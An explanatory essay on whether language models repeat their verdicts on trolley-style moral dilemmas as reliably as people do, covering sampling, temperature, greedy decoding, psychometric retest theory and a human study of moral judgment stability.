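# Do language models repeat their moral verdicts as reliably as people do?

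## Repeating a moral question to a person and to a language model

A sacrificial dilemma is a short story in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. Philosophers devised the best-known examples in the 1960s and 1970s, and psychologists have used them ever since to study how people make moral judgments. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have also posed these dilemmas to large language models, programs that generate text one small piece at a time. Both people and models sometimes reverse their answer when given the same dilemma again, but a reversal may not mean the same thing in both cases.

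In the Footbridge dilemma, a trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave this story and five similar ones to the same participants twice, six to eight days apart. They changed the characters' names the second time so that fewer people would remember having read the stories. About one participant in ten moved from one side of the rating scale to the other on Footbridge.

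A language model can give consistent verdicts on one moral dilemma and conflicting verdicts on a similar one. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, sent the footbridge version of the trolley problem 1,000 times to each of two OpenAI models from 2024, o1-mini and GPT-4o. The prompt asked whether to push the person off the bridge and requested only a yes or no and the number of people who would die. o1-mini answered yes 40.1% of the time and no 19.4% of the time, and most of its other replies were refusals. Two of its replies chosen at random would be a yes and a no about one time in six. GPT-4o never answered yes. On the original trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts the trolley onto a track with one person on it, o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time, while GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and most of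 its other replies evaded the question.

The *verdict* here is the answer alone, "push" or "don't push", without the reasons given for it. Verdicts and reasons can change independently. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five recent models with their reasoning mode on and off. Switching modes changed the verdict on 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the ethical theory the model named as its basis on 9% to 19%. Pfeffer and colleagues collected 1,000 runs per model for each dilemma, where a *run* is one fresh query with no memory of earlier queries.

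A person's moral verdict may change over a week because they thought about the case, or argued about it with a friend, and changed their mind for a reason. They may also have misread the scale or clicked carelessly. Or their situation may have influenced them, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention tiredness, alcohol and a smelly trash can next to the computer. The explanation matters because people hold moral judgments to a stricter standard than tastes. Someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next owes an explanation, while a diner who switches from pasta to pizza does not.

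Few of the reasons people change their moral verdicts apply to two runs of a language model, because the model doesn't reflect for a week or talk to a friend between them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists different causes: random sampling of the text, tiny numerical differences in the computation, and unannounced updates by the model's provider.

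### Consistent is not the same as correct

*Test–retest reliability* is how closely answers to the same items agree on two occasions. Psychologists usually report it as the correlation between the two sets of scores. Many treat 0.70 as adequate, though Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this threshold is only a convention.

If someone says on Monday that the agent should push and a week later that the agent should not, at least one of those verdicts is wrong, because the case has not changed. Nobody can tell which one without an independent way to check. But reliably giving the same verdict does not show that the verdict is right. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, compares this to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading every time but gives little indication of how hot the water is.

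o1-mini was almost perfectly consistent on the lever question, answering yes 99.2% of the time, but more runs would not settle whether yes is the right answer. A philosopher who thinks it right to sacrifice one life for five will count nearly all of those answers as correct, while one who thinks it wrong to kill an innocent person, however many lives it saves, will count nearly all of them as mistakes.

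### From scores to a verdict

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores depend on all the text so far. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, take readers through what happens next. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

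Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over all the tokens, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that divides the scores before they become probabilities. A token with a higher score always gets a higher probability, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that the reply has to be a single token, Yes or No, and that Yes scores 2.3 and No scores 2.0. (The scores are invented.) At $T = 1$ the calculation is short:

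- $e^{2.3} \approx 9.97$ and $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$, which add up to 17.36.
- The probability of Yes is 9.97 / 17.36, or about 0.574.
- The probability of No is 7.39 / 17.36, or about 0.426.

With two options, only the gap between the scores matters, so 12.3 against 12.0 would give the same result. A gap of about 0.3 would produce GPT-4o's behavior on the lever question, where 57.5% of the clear answers were yes. This comparison is only rough, because the actual replies were several tokens long and more than a quarter of them contained no clear yes or no.

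The computer then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and outputs Yes if the number is below 0.574 and No otherwise. A draw of 0.31 gives Yes and a draw of 0.80 gives No, even though the model, prompt and scores are identical in both runs. With these probabilities, two runs would disagree almost half the time.

An algorithm produces these random-looking numbers from a starting value, the *seed*, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same prompt, settings and seed will write the same text token for token, as long as the computation behind the scores is also exactly repeatable. Repeating a run with its old seed therefore gives no information about how often the model would have given the other verdict.

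Temperature controls how much the random draw affects the answer. With the same two scores, the probability of Yes is 0.537 at $T = 2$, 0.646 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.953 at $T = 0.1$. At very high temperatures, the choice approaches a coin toss. As $T$ falls towards zero, the probability of Yes approaches 1, but *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that every token keeps some probability as long as $T$ is above zero.

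*Greedy decoding* is the limit of this process as $T$ goes to zero: the most probable token wins every time, and there is no draw. Nobody can literally put $T = 0$ into the formula, since that would mean dividing by zero. Software that accepts a temperature of zero usually treats it as an instruction to take the top-scoring token. (If two tokens tie exactly, a fixed rule picks one, typically the one that comes first in the vocabulary.)

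In the example, greedy decoding gives Yes on every run. It would do the same if the scores were 12 and 2, a gap so wide that sampling at $T = 1$ would give No about once in 22,000 runs. A user who sees only the verdicts cannot tell these two cases apart.

### When the model writes before it answers

Many current models write out reasoning before they give a verdict. Each token they draw becomes part of the text on which all later scores depend, so the verdict depends on hundreds of draws instead of one, and any of them could in principle change it. The final Yes or No may look nearly certain in every run because the reasoning before it already favors one answer. The verdict is still uncertain because the model may write different reasoning each time.

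Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that change the outcome of a model's answer. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer, went back to each position, swapped in every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 new continuations from each swap. In some answers, a single token changed the final answer that most continuations reached. The share of questions with at least one abrupt shift ranged from none, on a simple coin-flip puzzle, to 63%, on a task about joining the last letters of names. GPT-3.5 is an old model and none of the seven tasks was a moral one, so these percentages are not direct evidence about moral verdicts today, but the same mechanism is present in any model that writes token by token.

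In one of their cases, the question depended on the identity of an actress. At the start of the answer, the most common outcome across the sampled continuations was the correct name, Robin Tunney. But the greedily decoded text named Mia Sara at its first step of reasoning, and almost every continuation from there ended in that wrong answer. This can happen because greedy decoding picks the most likely next token, which doesn't always lead to the most likely final answer.

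The same thing could happen with a dilemma. Suppose a model's reasoning begins with the word "Saving" 40% of the time and then always ends in Yes, while two other openings, at 30% each, always end in No. Sampled runs would answer No 60% of the time, but greedy decoding would answer Yes every time. For this reason, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single sample of a model's reasoning is not enough to understand how it reached a decision, and that researchers should resample the text many times. This mismatch cannot happen with a one-token reply, because the greedy verdict is then always the one that sampling would produce most often.

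There is evidence that the written reasoning often affects verdicts less than all this suggests. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in everyday dilemmas, the researchers interrupted models after each sentence of reasoning and forced an immediate answer. The answer typically stopped changing long before the reasoning ended. Madur similarly found that turning the reasoning on changed at most 9% of verdicts. How much one token can steer a moral verdict probably depends on how contested the case is.

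### Two questions, and who needs the answers

Lin's workflow paper describes rerunning a model with the same prompt and settings as "the direct computational analogue of repeated administration", meaning giving a person the same test again. The procedure is the same, but people live through a week of ordinary life between tests, while two model runs at the same settings may differ only in a pseudo-random number. If repeating the question measures different things in people and models, comparing a model's consistency with a published human correlation could mislead even when both numbers are accurate.

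It is also unclear whether greedy decoding removes a model's instability or only hides it. In the 2027 review, Lin treats the variation that sampling adds as irrelevant to measurement and says that temperature zero gives near-perfect consistency, but also warns that the most reliable setting may be the least representative of how people ordinarily use the model. In the workflow paper, Lin adds that outputs can vary even at temperature zero. Some users can no longer choose the temperature. According to a migration guide from OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature setting it receives.

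These questions matter to anyone who uses model verdicts as labels, for instance to sort thousands of online comments into acceptable and unacceptable. If the labels' test–retest reliability is 0.40, noise limits their correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome to the square root of 0.40, or about 0.63. Models differ in how consistently they repeat their verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), three runs gave identical verdicts on 96.1% of scenarios for GPT-4.1 and on 86.6% for a DeepSeek model. Greedy decoding would make the labels easier to reproduce, but it is much less clear whether it would make them any better.

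People who ask a model for advice normally see one run, so they can't know what another run would have told them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five. Their prompts varied in wording, so they did not test the effect of rerunning alone. They then showed the answers to participants and analyzed the 767 who correctly recalled the advice and its source. The advice shifted people's judgments in both the lever and footbridge versions, yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. In two studies with 1,925 people in total, Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice swayed decisions about as much as an expert's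 did, though not every kind of decision. Two people who bring the same problem to the same model can get opposite advice with sampling, while greedy decoding would probably give them the same advice, even when it is bad.

Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents must also decide what counts as one respondent. Lin warns against treating 1,000 outputs from one model as 1,000 independent participants, because the margins of error then come out far too small. Under greedy decoding, for example, all 1,000 replies would be nearly the same. The thousand runs that Pfeffer and colleagues collected from GPT-4o estimate how that model splits on the lever question to within about three percentage points, but together they count as only one respondent.

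## What counts as a retest for a model

How reliable GPT-4o looks on the lever question depends on whether its thousand answers count as coming from one respondent, and not everyone would count them that way. Two of its clear answers picked at random conflict about half the time. That looks erratic if a rerun is like asking the same person again, since only about one participant in ten switched sides on Footbridge in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. But the conflict is unremarkable if each rerun is like asking somebody else, because two random members of any group that splits nearly evenly over a dilemma disagree about as often. The comparison with Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants is loose, since the two dilemmas differ.

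### A rerun as a second administration

On the simplest view, running a model again counts as a retest. Test–retest reliability, as Lin's 2027 review defines it, requires the same entity on both occasions. A model whose weights (the numbers it acquired in training) have not changed is the same entity in a stricter sense than a person is after a week. In Lin's workflow paper, the researcher runs the whole questionnaire in a new session to get one score, then repeats this between 5 and 100 times, or until the 95% confidence interval for the average is narrow enough, say ±0.2 on a five-point scale. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also treats each model as one independent entity, and runs each personality scale 100 times to provide data for a comparison with human test–retest reliability.

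The best argument for this retest view comes from classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology. The theory treats an observed score as a true score plus an error, and defines the true score as the average a person would get if they repeated the test endlessly under identical conditions. Nobody can test a person this way, because people remember, learn and get bored. In 1959 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld proposed a thought experiment that avoids this problem. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown, who is unsure what he thinks of the United Nations, for his opinion, then washes his brain and asks again, many times over. Mr. Brown's true score is the proportion of his answers that are favorable.

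Opening a new conversation with a model makes possible the repeated measurement that Lazarsfeld could only imagine. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, describe repeated scores within one person as a thought model that no experiment can realize with human beings. With a language model, the experiment can be run for a few cents. Someone who holds the retest view can therefore say that human retests approximate the true retest that a model allows.

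Lin does not go that far, and adds a point that is close to the rival view: because a model carries nothing over from one session to the next, rerunning it shows how random its responses to a given input are, whereas a human retest usually assesses whether a trait is stable over time.

### A rerun as another draw from a fixed distribution

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 questions about their own behavior, such as whether they volunteer more background than the user asked for. Each model answered each question 30 times at temperature 1, always in a new conversation. Contreras averaged runs 1 to 15 and runs 16 to 30 separately and correlated the two sets of averages across the models. For the five traits the questionnaire measures, the correlations ranged from 0.965 to 0.994. Contreras calls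 this consistency "fundamentally different from human test-retest reliability, where memory, mood, and context introduce noise."

The same paper's methods section describes the same correlation as "equivalent to test-retest" because the conversations share no state. The paper thus gives the absence of memory as a reason both to call the procedure a retest and to set it apart from human retests. Both descriptions are defensible, because a memoryless rerun closely fits the textbook definition of a replication but has little in common with retesting a person a week later.

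A further result in the paper supports the fixed-distribution view more directly. Seven of the models expose the probabilities they assign to each possible answer. For these, Contreras calculated the expected score straight from the probabilities, with no repetition, and it correlated 0.999 with the average of the 30 runs. In other words, the reruns recovered what a single pass had already contained. In the earlier Yes-or-No example, the probabilities alone give the chance that two runs disagree, 2 × 0.574 × 0.426 = 49%, before anyone does a second run. There is no such calculation for a person. (When a model writes out its reasoning first, one pass no longer gives the probabilities of the verdicts, but the distribution is just as fixed.)

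The correlations themselves need careful reading, because each one compares averages over 15 runs and at least 10 questions. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates the reliability of an average to that of its parts, gives the correlation to expect between two single passes through the questionnaire:

$$r_1 = \frac{r_{15}}{15 - 14\,r_{15}}$$

A correlation of 0.994 between averages corresponds to about 0.92 between single passes, and 0.965 corresponds to only about 0.65. The lowest correlation is for deference, on which all 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5. When scores differ this little, a small amount of noise can change the models' ranking. A human retest correlation normally compares one administration of a test with one other, so the comparable figure for deference is about 0.65, not 0.965.

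### Whether memory inflates human consistency

Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, derives what a retest correlation contains when people change between tests and when their first answer affects their second. With the symbols simplified, the result is:

$$r_{\text{retest}} = s\,\rho + c\,(1-\rho)$$

Here $\rho$ is the reliability of the test, meaning the share of variance in scores that comes from true scores. The correlation between people's true scores on the two occasions is $s$, and the correlation between their errors is $c$. For an unchanged model in new conversations, $s$ is 1 and $c$ is 0, so the retest correlation equals the reliability.

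We can't safely assume either condition for people. Even for traits that psychologists call stable, Groh reports retest correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. If the test has a reliability of 0.90 and the true scores correlate at 0.80, the retest correlation falls to 0.72. Memory, by contrast, raises the retest correlation. A participant who misread a dilemma and remembers a week later having said "push" will probably say "push" again, repeating the error. This makes $c$ positive, and the participant looks more reliable than they are.

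A single retest correlation can't separate a test's reliability from memory of the first answer and genuine changes of mind. A test with a reliability of 0.60, true scores that correlate at 0.90 and errors that correlate at $c = 0.50$ has a retest correlation of 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. A test with a reliability of 0.80, true scores that correlate at 0.925 and no carry-over also gives 0.74. Memory of the first answer very likely inflates human consistency, but genuine changes of mind lower it, and a published figure reflects the net effect. Changing the characters' names, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did, should reduce $c$ but may not bring it to zero.

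Defenders of the fixed-distribution view object to comparing a model's correlation with a human one. They argue that the model's correlation estimates $\rho$, while the human correlation is also lowered by what happens to people in the week between tests and raised by their memory of their first answers.

### Many runs as many people

Other researchers treat repeated runs as answers from different people. *Out of One, Many* (2022) introduced "silicon sampling", which uses a single model, GPT-3, to simulate a population of survey respondents. The researchers gave each prompt a different first-person backstory, with details such as age, race and party. They argued that a language model has many biases rather than one, because it has picked up the attitudes of many groups. If so, the model may not have a single view to measure.

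*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) treats each run of a model as one simulated participant, recording, for instance, how many electric shocks that participant administered in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. The probability of a choice is then the fraction of simulated participants who would make it if the simulation were repeated indefinitely. On this reading, the 0.574 that a defender of the fixed-distribution view takes as one model's leaning is a vote of 57.4% to 42.6%. Studies in moral psychology have both borrowed this idea and reversed it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares 60 runs of each model with the choices of a human sample, while *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) pools the answers of 132 people into a single "survey respondent" to compare with each model.

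If repeated runs of a model stand for different people, their answers should vary about as much as people's do. In recent tests, they usually vary less. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini descriptions of people, or personas, and ran each one repeatedly. The variance between runs of the same persona was 0.098, about 12% of the 0.808 variance among real people that the persona did not predict. Part of the human variance is probably momentary noise in people's answers, so the gap between run variance and lasting differences among people may be somewhat smaller. *CogGym* (2026), a project comparing human and machine cognition, likewise found that runs at temperature 1 cluster on one answer and reproduce only a fraction of the variability between people. Increasing the number of runs of one model from 5 to 50 did not bring its answers closer to people's.

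None of these were tests of moral dilemmas, and GPT-4o's answers to the lever question were spread about as widely as answers to a yes-or-no question can be. But a model's answers can vary as much as people's without varying in the same way. People who would pull the lever differ from people who wouldn't, and the difference shows up in their answers to other dilemmas. If a model gets each dilemma in a new conversation with the same prompt, its answer to the lever question in run 12 has no bearing on its answer to Footbridge in run 12, so the correlation between the two across runs is zero by design. Lin asks that a convincing simulation reproduce the correlations among variables as well as averages and spreads, and rerunning the same prompt in this way cannot reproduce those correlations.

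Supporters of silicon sampling can fairly reply that they never relied on rerunning a prompt without a backstory. They expect the backstory to shape most of the response, and in principle it can make one simulated person's answers consistent with each other. The population view is therefore a claim about personas, and it is much weaker as a claim about rerunning a fixed prompt.

### What each kind of change resembles in people

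Repeating a query normally also changes the sampling seed. Repeating it with the old seed is closest to photocopying a person's completed questionnaire instead of asking them again. Stored replies have the same effect. Lin warns that some research software saves a model's reply and returns it when the query is repeated, which would look like perfect reliability.

Rerunning a model with a new seed produces variation most like a person's momentary slips, or the nearly random answers of someone with no firm opinion. It is a poor match for the effect of mood. A tired participant is tired for all six dilemmas, so the errors tend to be correlated, whereas sampling noise affects each dilemma independently if each gets its own conversation. Averaging over many dilemmas therefore reduces sampling noise faster than it reduces the effect of a bad mood.

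The word "seed" can also refer to how questions are assigned. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) created 30 "LLM-participants" per model, each with its own fixed seed that determined which questions it received and in what order. The same model answered for all 30 participants.

Changing a model's temperature is more like switching to a noisier respondent than like asking the same person again on another day. A person's opinion can move in either direction between days, but for a one-word reply, temperature only moves the probabilities towards or away from an even split, so the most likely answer stays the same. With written reasoning, even the most likely answer can change. The comparison with a noisier person is also limited, because the researcher sets the temperature, whereas carelessness is a trait of the person. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error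 in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compares temperature to a dose.

The same temperature setting affects different models very differently. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) asked models for word associations 100 times per cue. At temperature 1, a Qwen model gave fewer than five different first answers to every cue, while a Mistral model gave more than ten for three quarters of them. Even at temperature 2, Qwen's answers hardly varied. Higher temperatures also generally made the models' associations less typical of those people give. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and a model interpret words such as "only", found that the model's answers stayed highly stable from temperature 0 to 2. It describes the variation between runs as noise around one fixed judgment,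 and the variation between people as real differences in interpretation.

Conversation history is the closest thing a model has to memory. The model computes its next scores from text that includes earlier questions and answers, so these can produce the order effects and carry-over that psychologists worry about in people. A researcher could imitate a human retest by leaving the first verdict in the conversation and asking the dilemma again. But the model's input would then contain the exact wording of its earlier answer, while a person retested a week later has at most a vague recollection of theirs. Lin mentions that in very long sessions the earliest text drops out of the window the model can use, which is roughly like forgetting.

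In a silent update, the provider replaces a model's weights without changing its name. Of the items on the list, only this one resembles a person changing their mind, or perhaps being replaced by someone else. Lin considers it the greatest threat to reproducing results and cites measurements showing that GPT-4's performance on several benchmarks changed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions. In Groh's formula, $s$ is exactly 1 while the weights stay the same, and an update lowers it. Comparing two versions of a model is closer to retesting a person after a week's reflection than comparing two runs of the same version.

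Training the same model again from a new seed would change the random starting weights and the order of the training text. The result would be a different respondent, comparable to an identical twin raised in the same house. The differences between the two models may be small, but rerunning only one of them would never reveal them. Models from one company are also related. Contreras notes that they share training data and methods, so 25 models amount to fewer than 25 independent respondents.

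### Who is the respondent, and what is an occasion?

The three views give different answers to both questions:

| View | The respondent | An occasion | Disagreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | The model | Each new session | Unreliability, as in a person |
| Fixed distribution | The model together with its prompt and settings | Nothing new happens until one of these changes | How evenly the probabilities are split |
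| Population | Each simulated person | Normally only one per simulated person | Disagreement between people |

A new persona in the prompt is a new situation for the same respondent if the respondent is the weights alone, but it makes a new respondent if the prompt counts as part of the respondent. Lin's workflow paper allows either view because its unit depends on the study. The unit is the model when a study compares models, the prompt when it compares prompts, and the session when it tests reliability by rerunning.

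In the population row, a simulated person who answers only once has no retest, so the method cannot separate noise in that person's answers from differences between people. *Answering the persona, not the person* solved this by running every persona several times, but this means accepting that reruns of one persona are repeated answers by one respondent.

*Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* describes any set of human test scores as the result of two random steps. A researcher first draws people from a population, then draws a score from each person's own distribution of possible scores. Defenders of the retest and fixed-distribution views treat rerunning a model as the second step, while defenders of the population view treat it as the first.

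### Splitting the variance by source

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, lets researchers collect data before deciding what counts as a retest. It estimates a separate variance for each thing that could have been different, such as the question, the wording, the rater or the day, rather than splitting each result into a true score and a single error term. The researcher then specifies which differences the study is about, called the *object of measurement*, and treats the other sources of variance that interfere with measuring them as error.

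Suppose that several models each answer one dilemma under several personas, with several runs per persona. In the simplest case the variance of the verdicts, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, has three parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{persona}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}$$

Suppose the variance in one set of answers splits into parts of 0.10, 0.06 for persona and 0.04 for run (all invented values). If the respondent is a model with a particular persona, only the run variance is error, and the reliability of a single answer is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80. If the respondent is the model whatever its persona, persona variance is also error, and the reliability drops to 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50. On the population view, the quantity of interest is the variance within each model, 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, which is not a reliability and ought to match the variance between people.

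Published studies already make different choices of object. Contreras measures models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands models recommend, measures differences between prompts and gives this coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_P}{\sigma^2_P + \sigma^2_{PI}/n_I + \sigma^2_{PM}/n_M + \sigma^2_\epsilon/(n_I n_M)}$$

The numerator is the variance between prompts. The denominator adds to this the variance in how prompts' results shift from run to run and from model to model, plus the residual variance, each divided by the number of runs $n_I$, the number of models $n_M$, or both. With a single model and every prompt run equally often, the ratio reduces to the intraclass correlation, which will help later to put people and models on one scale. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) goes further and treats the models as measuring instruments, so a difference between two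 models counts as error, like a difference between two thermometers.

The divisors show where more data would help. If most of the error comes from differences between models, another thousand runs of one model will barely reduce it. Messing found a similar pattern when three models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Noise between reruns contributed less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges with no reruns cut the standard error by 49%. A full design with five prompts and eight runs of everything cut it by only about 5 more percentage points and required far more runs.

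Messing points out that rerun noise was a large component for individual items, and became negligible in the overall score only because that score averages over so many of them. The result therefore doesn't show that reruns hardly vary, and someone who asks a model about one dilemma, once, gets no benefit from the averaging.

In these terms, the three views differ on which human variance should be compared with $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$. On the retest view, it is everything that makes a person's second answer differ from the first. On the fixed-distribution view, it is only the momentary noise, because an unchanged model has nothing that corresponds to a person's good and bad days. On the population view, it is the variance between people, and the 12% figure is evidence against this view. Generalizability theory cannot settle what counts as a retest, but it does show which measurements are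 missing, and most of them are measurements of people. To separate a person's bad day from a careless click, a researcher would have to ask the same dilemma at least twice on each of two days, but memory of the first answer distorts the second most when both are given on the same day.

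## People who judge the same sacrificial dilemma a week later

Few researchers have given people the same sacrificial dilemma twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found only one earlier study that directly examined whether moral judgments stay the same over time. Their own study is more useful for comparison with language models, because they counted how many individual verdicts changed as well as reporting correlations.

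The researchers recruited 461 people, over 90% of them British, through Prolific, an online pool of paid participants. Everyone rated the six dilemmas on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. In every dilemma, the action caused one death and saved five people. Each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order in both sessions, so a change of order cannot explain changes in their answers. Each session also contained a fake dilemma that ended by telling readers which answer to select, and the researchers excluded anyone who chose a different one. After exclusions and some dropouts, 288 people remained.

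### How many people changed sides

Rehren's (2020) master's thesis on the same data, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, includes the full wording of the six stories. The figures below come from the later paper and compare the first two sessions. A reversal is a change from one side of the midpoint to the other.

| Dilemma | Proposed action | Correlation | Ratings that changed | Reversals |
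|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Make noises that draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | Divert poison gas from a room with five workers to a room with one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | Push a large man in front of a runaway railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | Kill a patient during routine surgery and use the organs to save five others | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
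| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that the other five can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find and kill everyone | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Overall | | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of the changed ratings stayed on the same side of the scale, for instance when someone softened a "definitely should not". Besides the 14% that crossed the midpoint, about 11% moved onto or off it. The reversals covered 3.56 points on average, more than half the length of the scale, so they were not mostly small adjustments by people near the middle.

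The correlations and the reversal rates rank the dilemmas differently. Transplant had the fewest reversals but the second-lowest correlation, probably because most people firmly reject killing the patient. When people's answers are this similar, as the models' scores for deference were, a few large changes can lower the correlation a lot. The reversal rate is therefore the better measure of how often a verdict will change.

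Across all six dilemmas, 46% of participants never reversed a verdict, 33% reversed one, and 21% reversed two or more. This is close to what chance would produce if everyone were equally changeable. If reversals on different dilemmas were independent, the rates in the table imply that about 41% of people would never reverse. So most people seem to be somewhat unreliable on some dilemmas, and the instability did not come mainly from a small group of erratic participants.

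### Whether people changed their minds for reasons

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested what they call the *reasons hypothesis*, that people mostly change their verdicts because they have reflected or heard a good argument. They invited the participants back for a third session after another six to eight days, and the final sample included 241 people.

Answers were slightly more consistent between the second and third sessions. The overall correlation was 0.74, 43% of ratings changed and 12% reversed. The correlation for Footbridge was 0.85. Rehren gives a correlation of 0.67 between the first two sessions for the same 241 people, so the rise did not come from less consistent participants dropping out. People may have formed firmer opinions by then, or remembered more after reading the stories twice. The margins of error overlap, so part of the rise may also be due to chance.

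The first test of the reasons hypothesis was whether changes lasted. If a person finds a good reason to switch from "should" to "should not", the new verdict should normally still be there a week later. In fact, people who had reversed on a dilemma between the first two sessions were more likely to reverse on it again, with odds 4.94 times as high as for those who had not. Combined with the overall reversal rates, this implies that roughly 32% of the people who had reversed did so again, against about 9% of the rest. (The conversion is rough, because the odds ratio comes from a model that also adjusts for the person and the dilemma. Rehren's earlier analysis put the ratio at 7.61, which would mean about 39%.)

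If each person said "should" with a fixed probability every week, as an unchanged language model does on every run, half of those who switched on their second answer would return to their first answer on the third. This holds whatever the probability, because yes-then-no and no-then-yes are equally common. If the switches were lasting changes of mind, almost nobody would return. The estimates of 32% and 39% are closer to half than to zero, and they would probably be higher if participants could not choose "neither" or remember their last answer.

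The size and direction of the changes give a second estimate. For each dilemma, Rehren used the change in a person's rating over the first week to predict the change over the second, and found a slope of −0.39. People who had moved up the scale tended to come back down. Suppose that every rating includes a temporary deviation with variance $\sigma^2_e$, which disappears by the next session, and that lasting changes over the first week have variance $\sigma^2_L$. The expected slope is then:

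$$b = -\frac{\sigma^2_e}{\sigma^2_L + 2\sigma^2_e}$$

The slope is zero if all changes last and −0.5 if none do. A slope of −0.39 means that temporary deviations made up about 78% of the variance in the first week's changes. This assumes that neither the temporary deviations nor the lasting changes are correlated from week to week.

The test assumes that reasoned changes last, and a recent experiment provides some evidence that they do. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas. A week later, the participants discussed each dilemma with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from overall consequences, and then judged it again. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in the weight they gave to moral rules and by 0.98 in the weight they gave to consequences.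 After two more weeks without the chatbot, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. The experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas again without a discussion, and stable group averages don't prove that each person kept the same verdicts. But changes that follow an argument seem to last much better than the unprompted ones did.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong next checked whether reflective people changed their verdicts more often. Participants filled in one questionnaire on open-minded thinking and another on how much they enjoy mental effort, then solved seven math problems with tempting wrong answers. None of the three scores predicted whether a rating would change. People who enjoyed mental effort were slightly more likely to reverse their verdicts, while those who did well on the math problems were slightly less likely to. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because participants'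 answers within the mental effort questionnaire were barely consistent with one another, and reflective people might well have settled their views on killing one to save five long before the study began.

Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study. About 47% said they had, and 16% said that this had changed their mind about at least one dilemma. Those who reported a change of mind accounted for 19% of all reversals, barely more than their share of the sample, so their reports were almost no help in identifying who had reversed a verdict.

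Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that self-reports can be wrong in both directions. People may forget that they reflected, or not know what changed their minds. The researchers suggest that a better test would give some participants arguments against their own verdicts between sessions. Reasons may still explain a minority of the changes, which is consistent with the lasting 22% in the slope calculation, but they are very unlikely to explain most of the changes.

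### Bad measurements or changeable judgments

If reasons don't explain the reversals, participants' moral views may have hardly changed, and the study may have measured them badly. Participants earned a dollar per session for reading about sharks and poison gas, and critics of this kind of research doubt that people take such stories seriously. Of the 356 people who returned for the second session, 68 failed an attention check they had passed the week before, which suggests careless reading. The researchers excluded them, but one check can't catch everyone who skims a story.

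The other possibility is that people's judgments shift with circumstances such as tiredness or mood. The persistence results can't distinguish this from careless clicking, because neither a bad day nor a careless click affects answers a week later. The 78% reflects both, but only momentary noise such as a careless click has a counterpart in reruns of a model. Three answers per dilemma are also too few to estimate how often any one person would say "should", which is why the ten sessions of kidney choices in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* are valuable.

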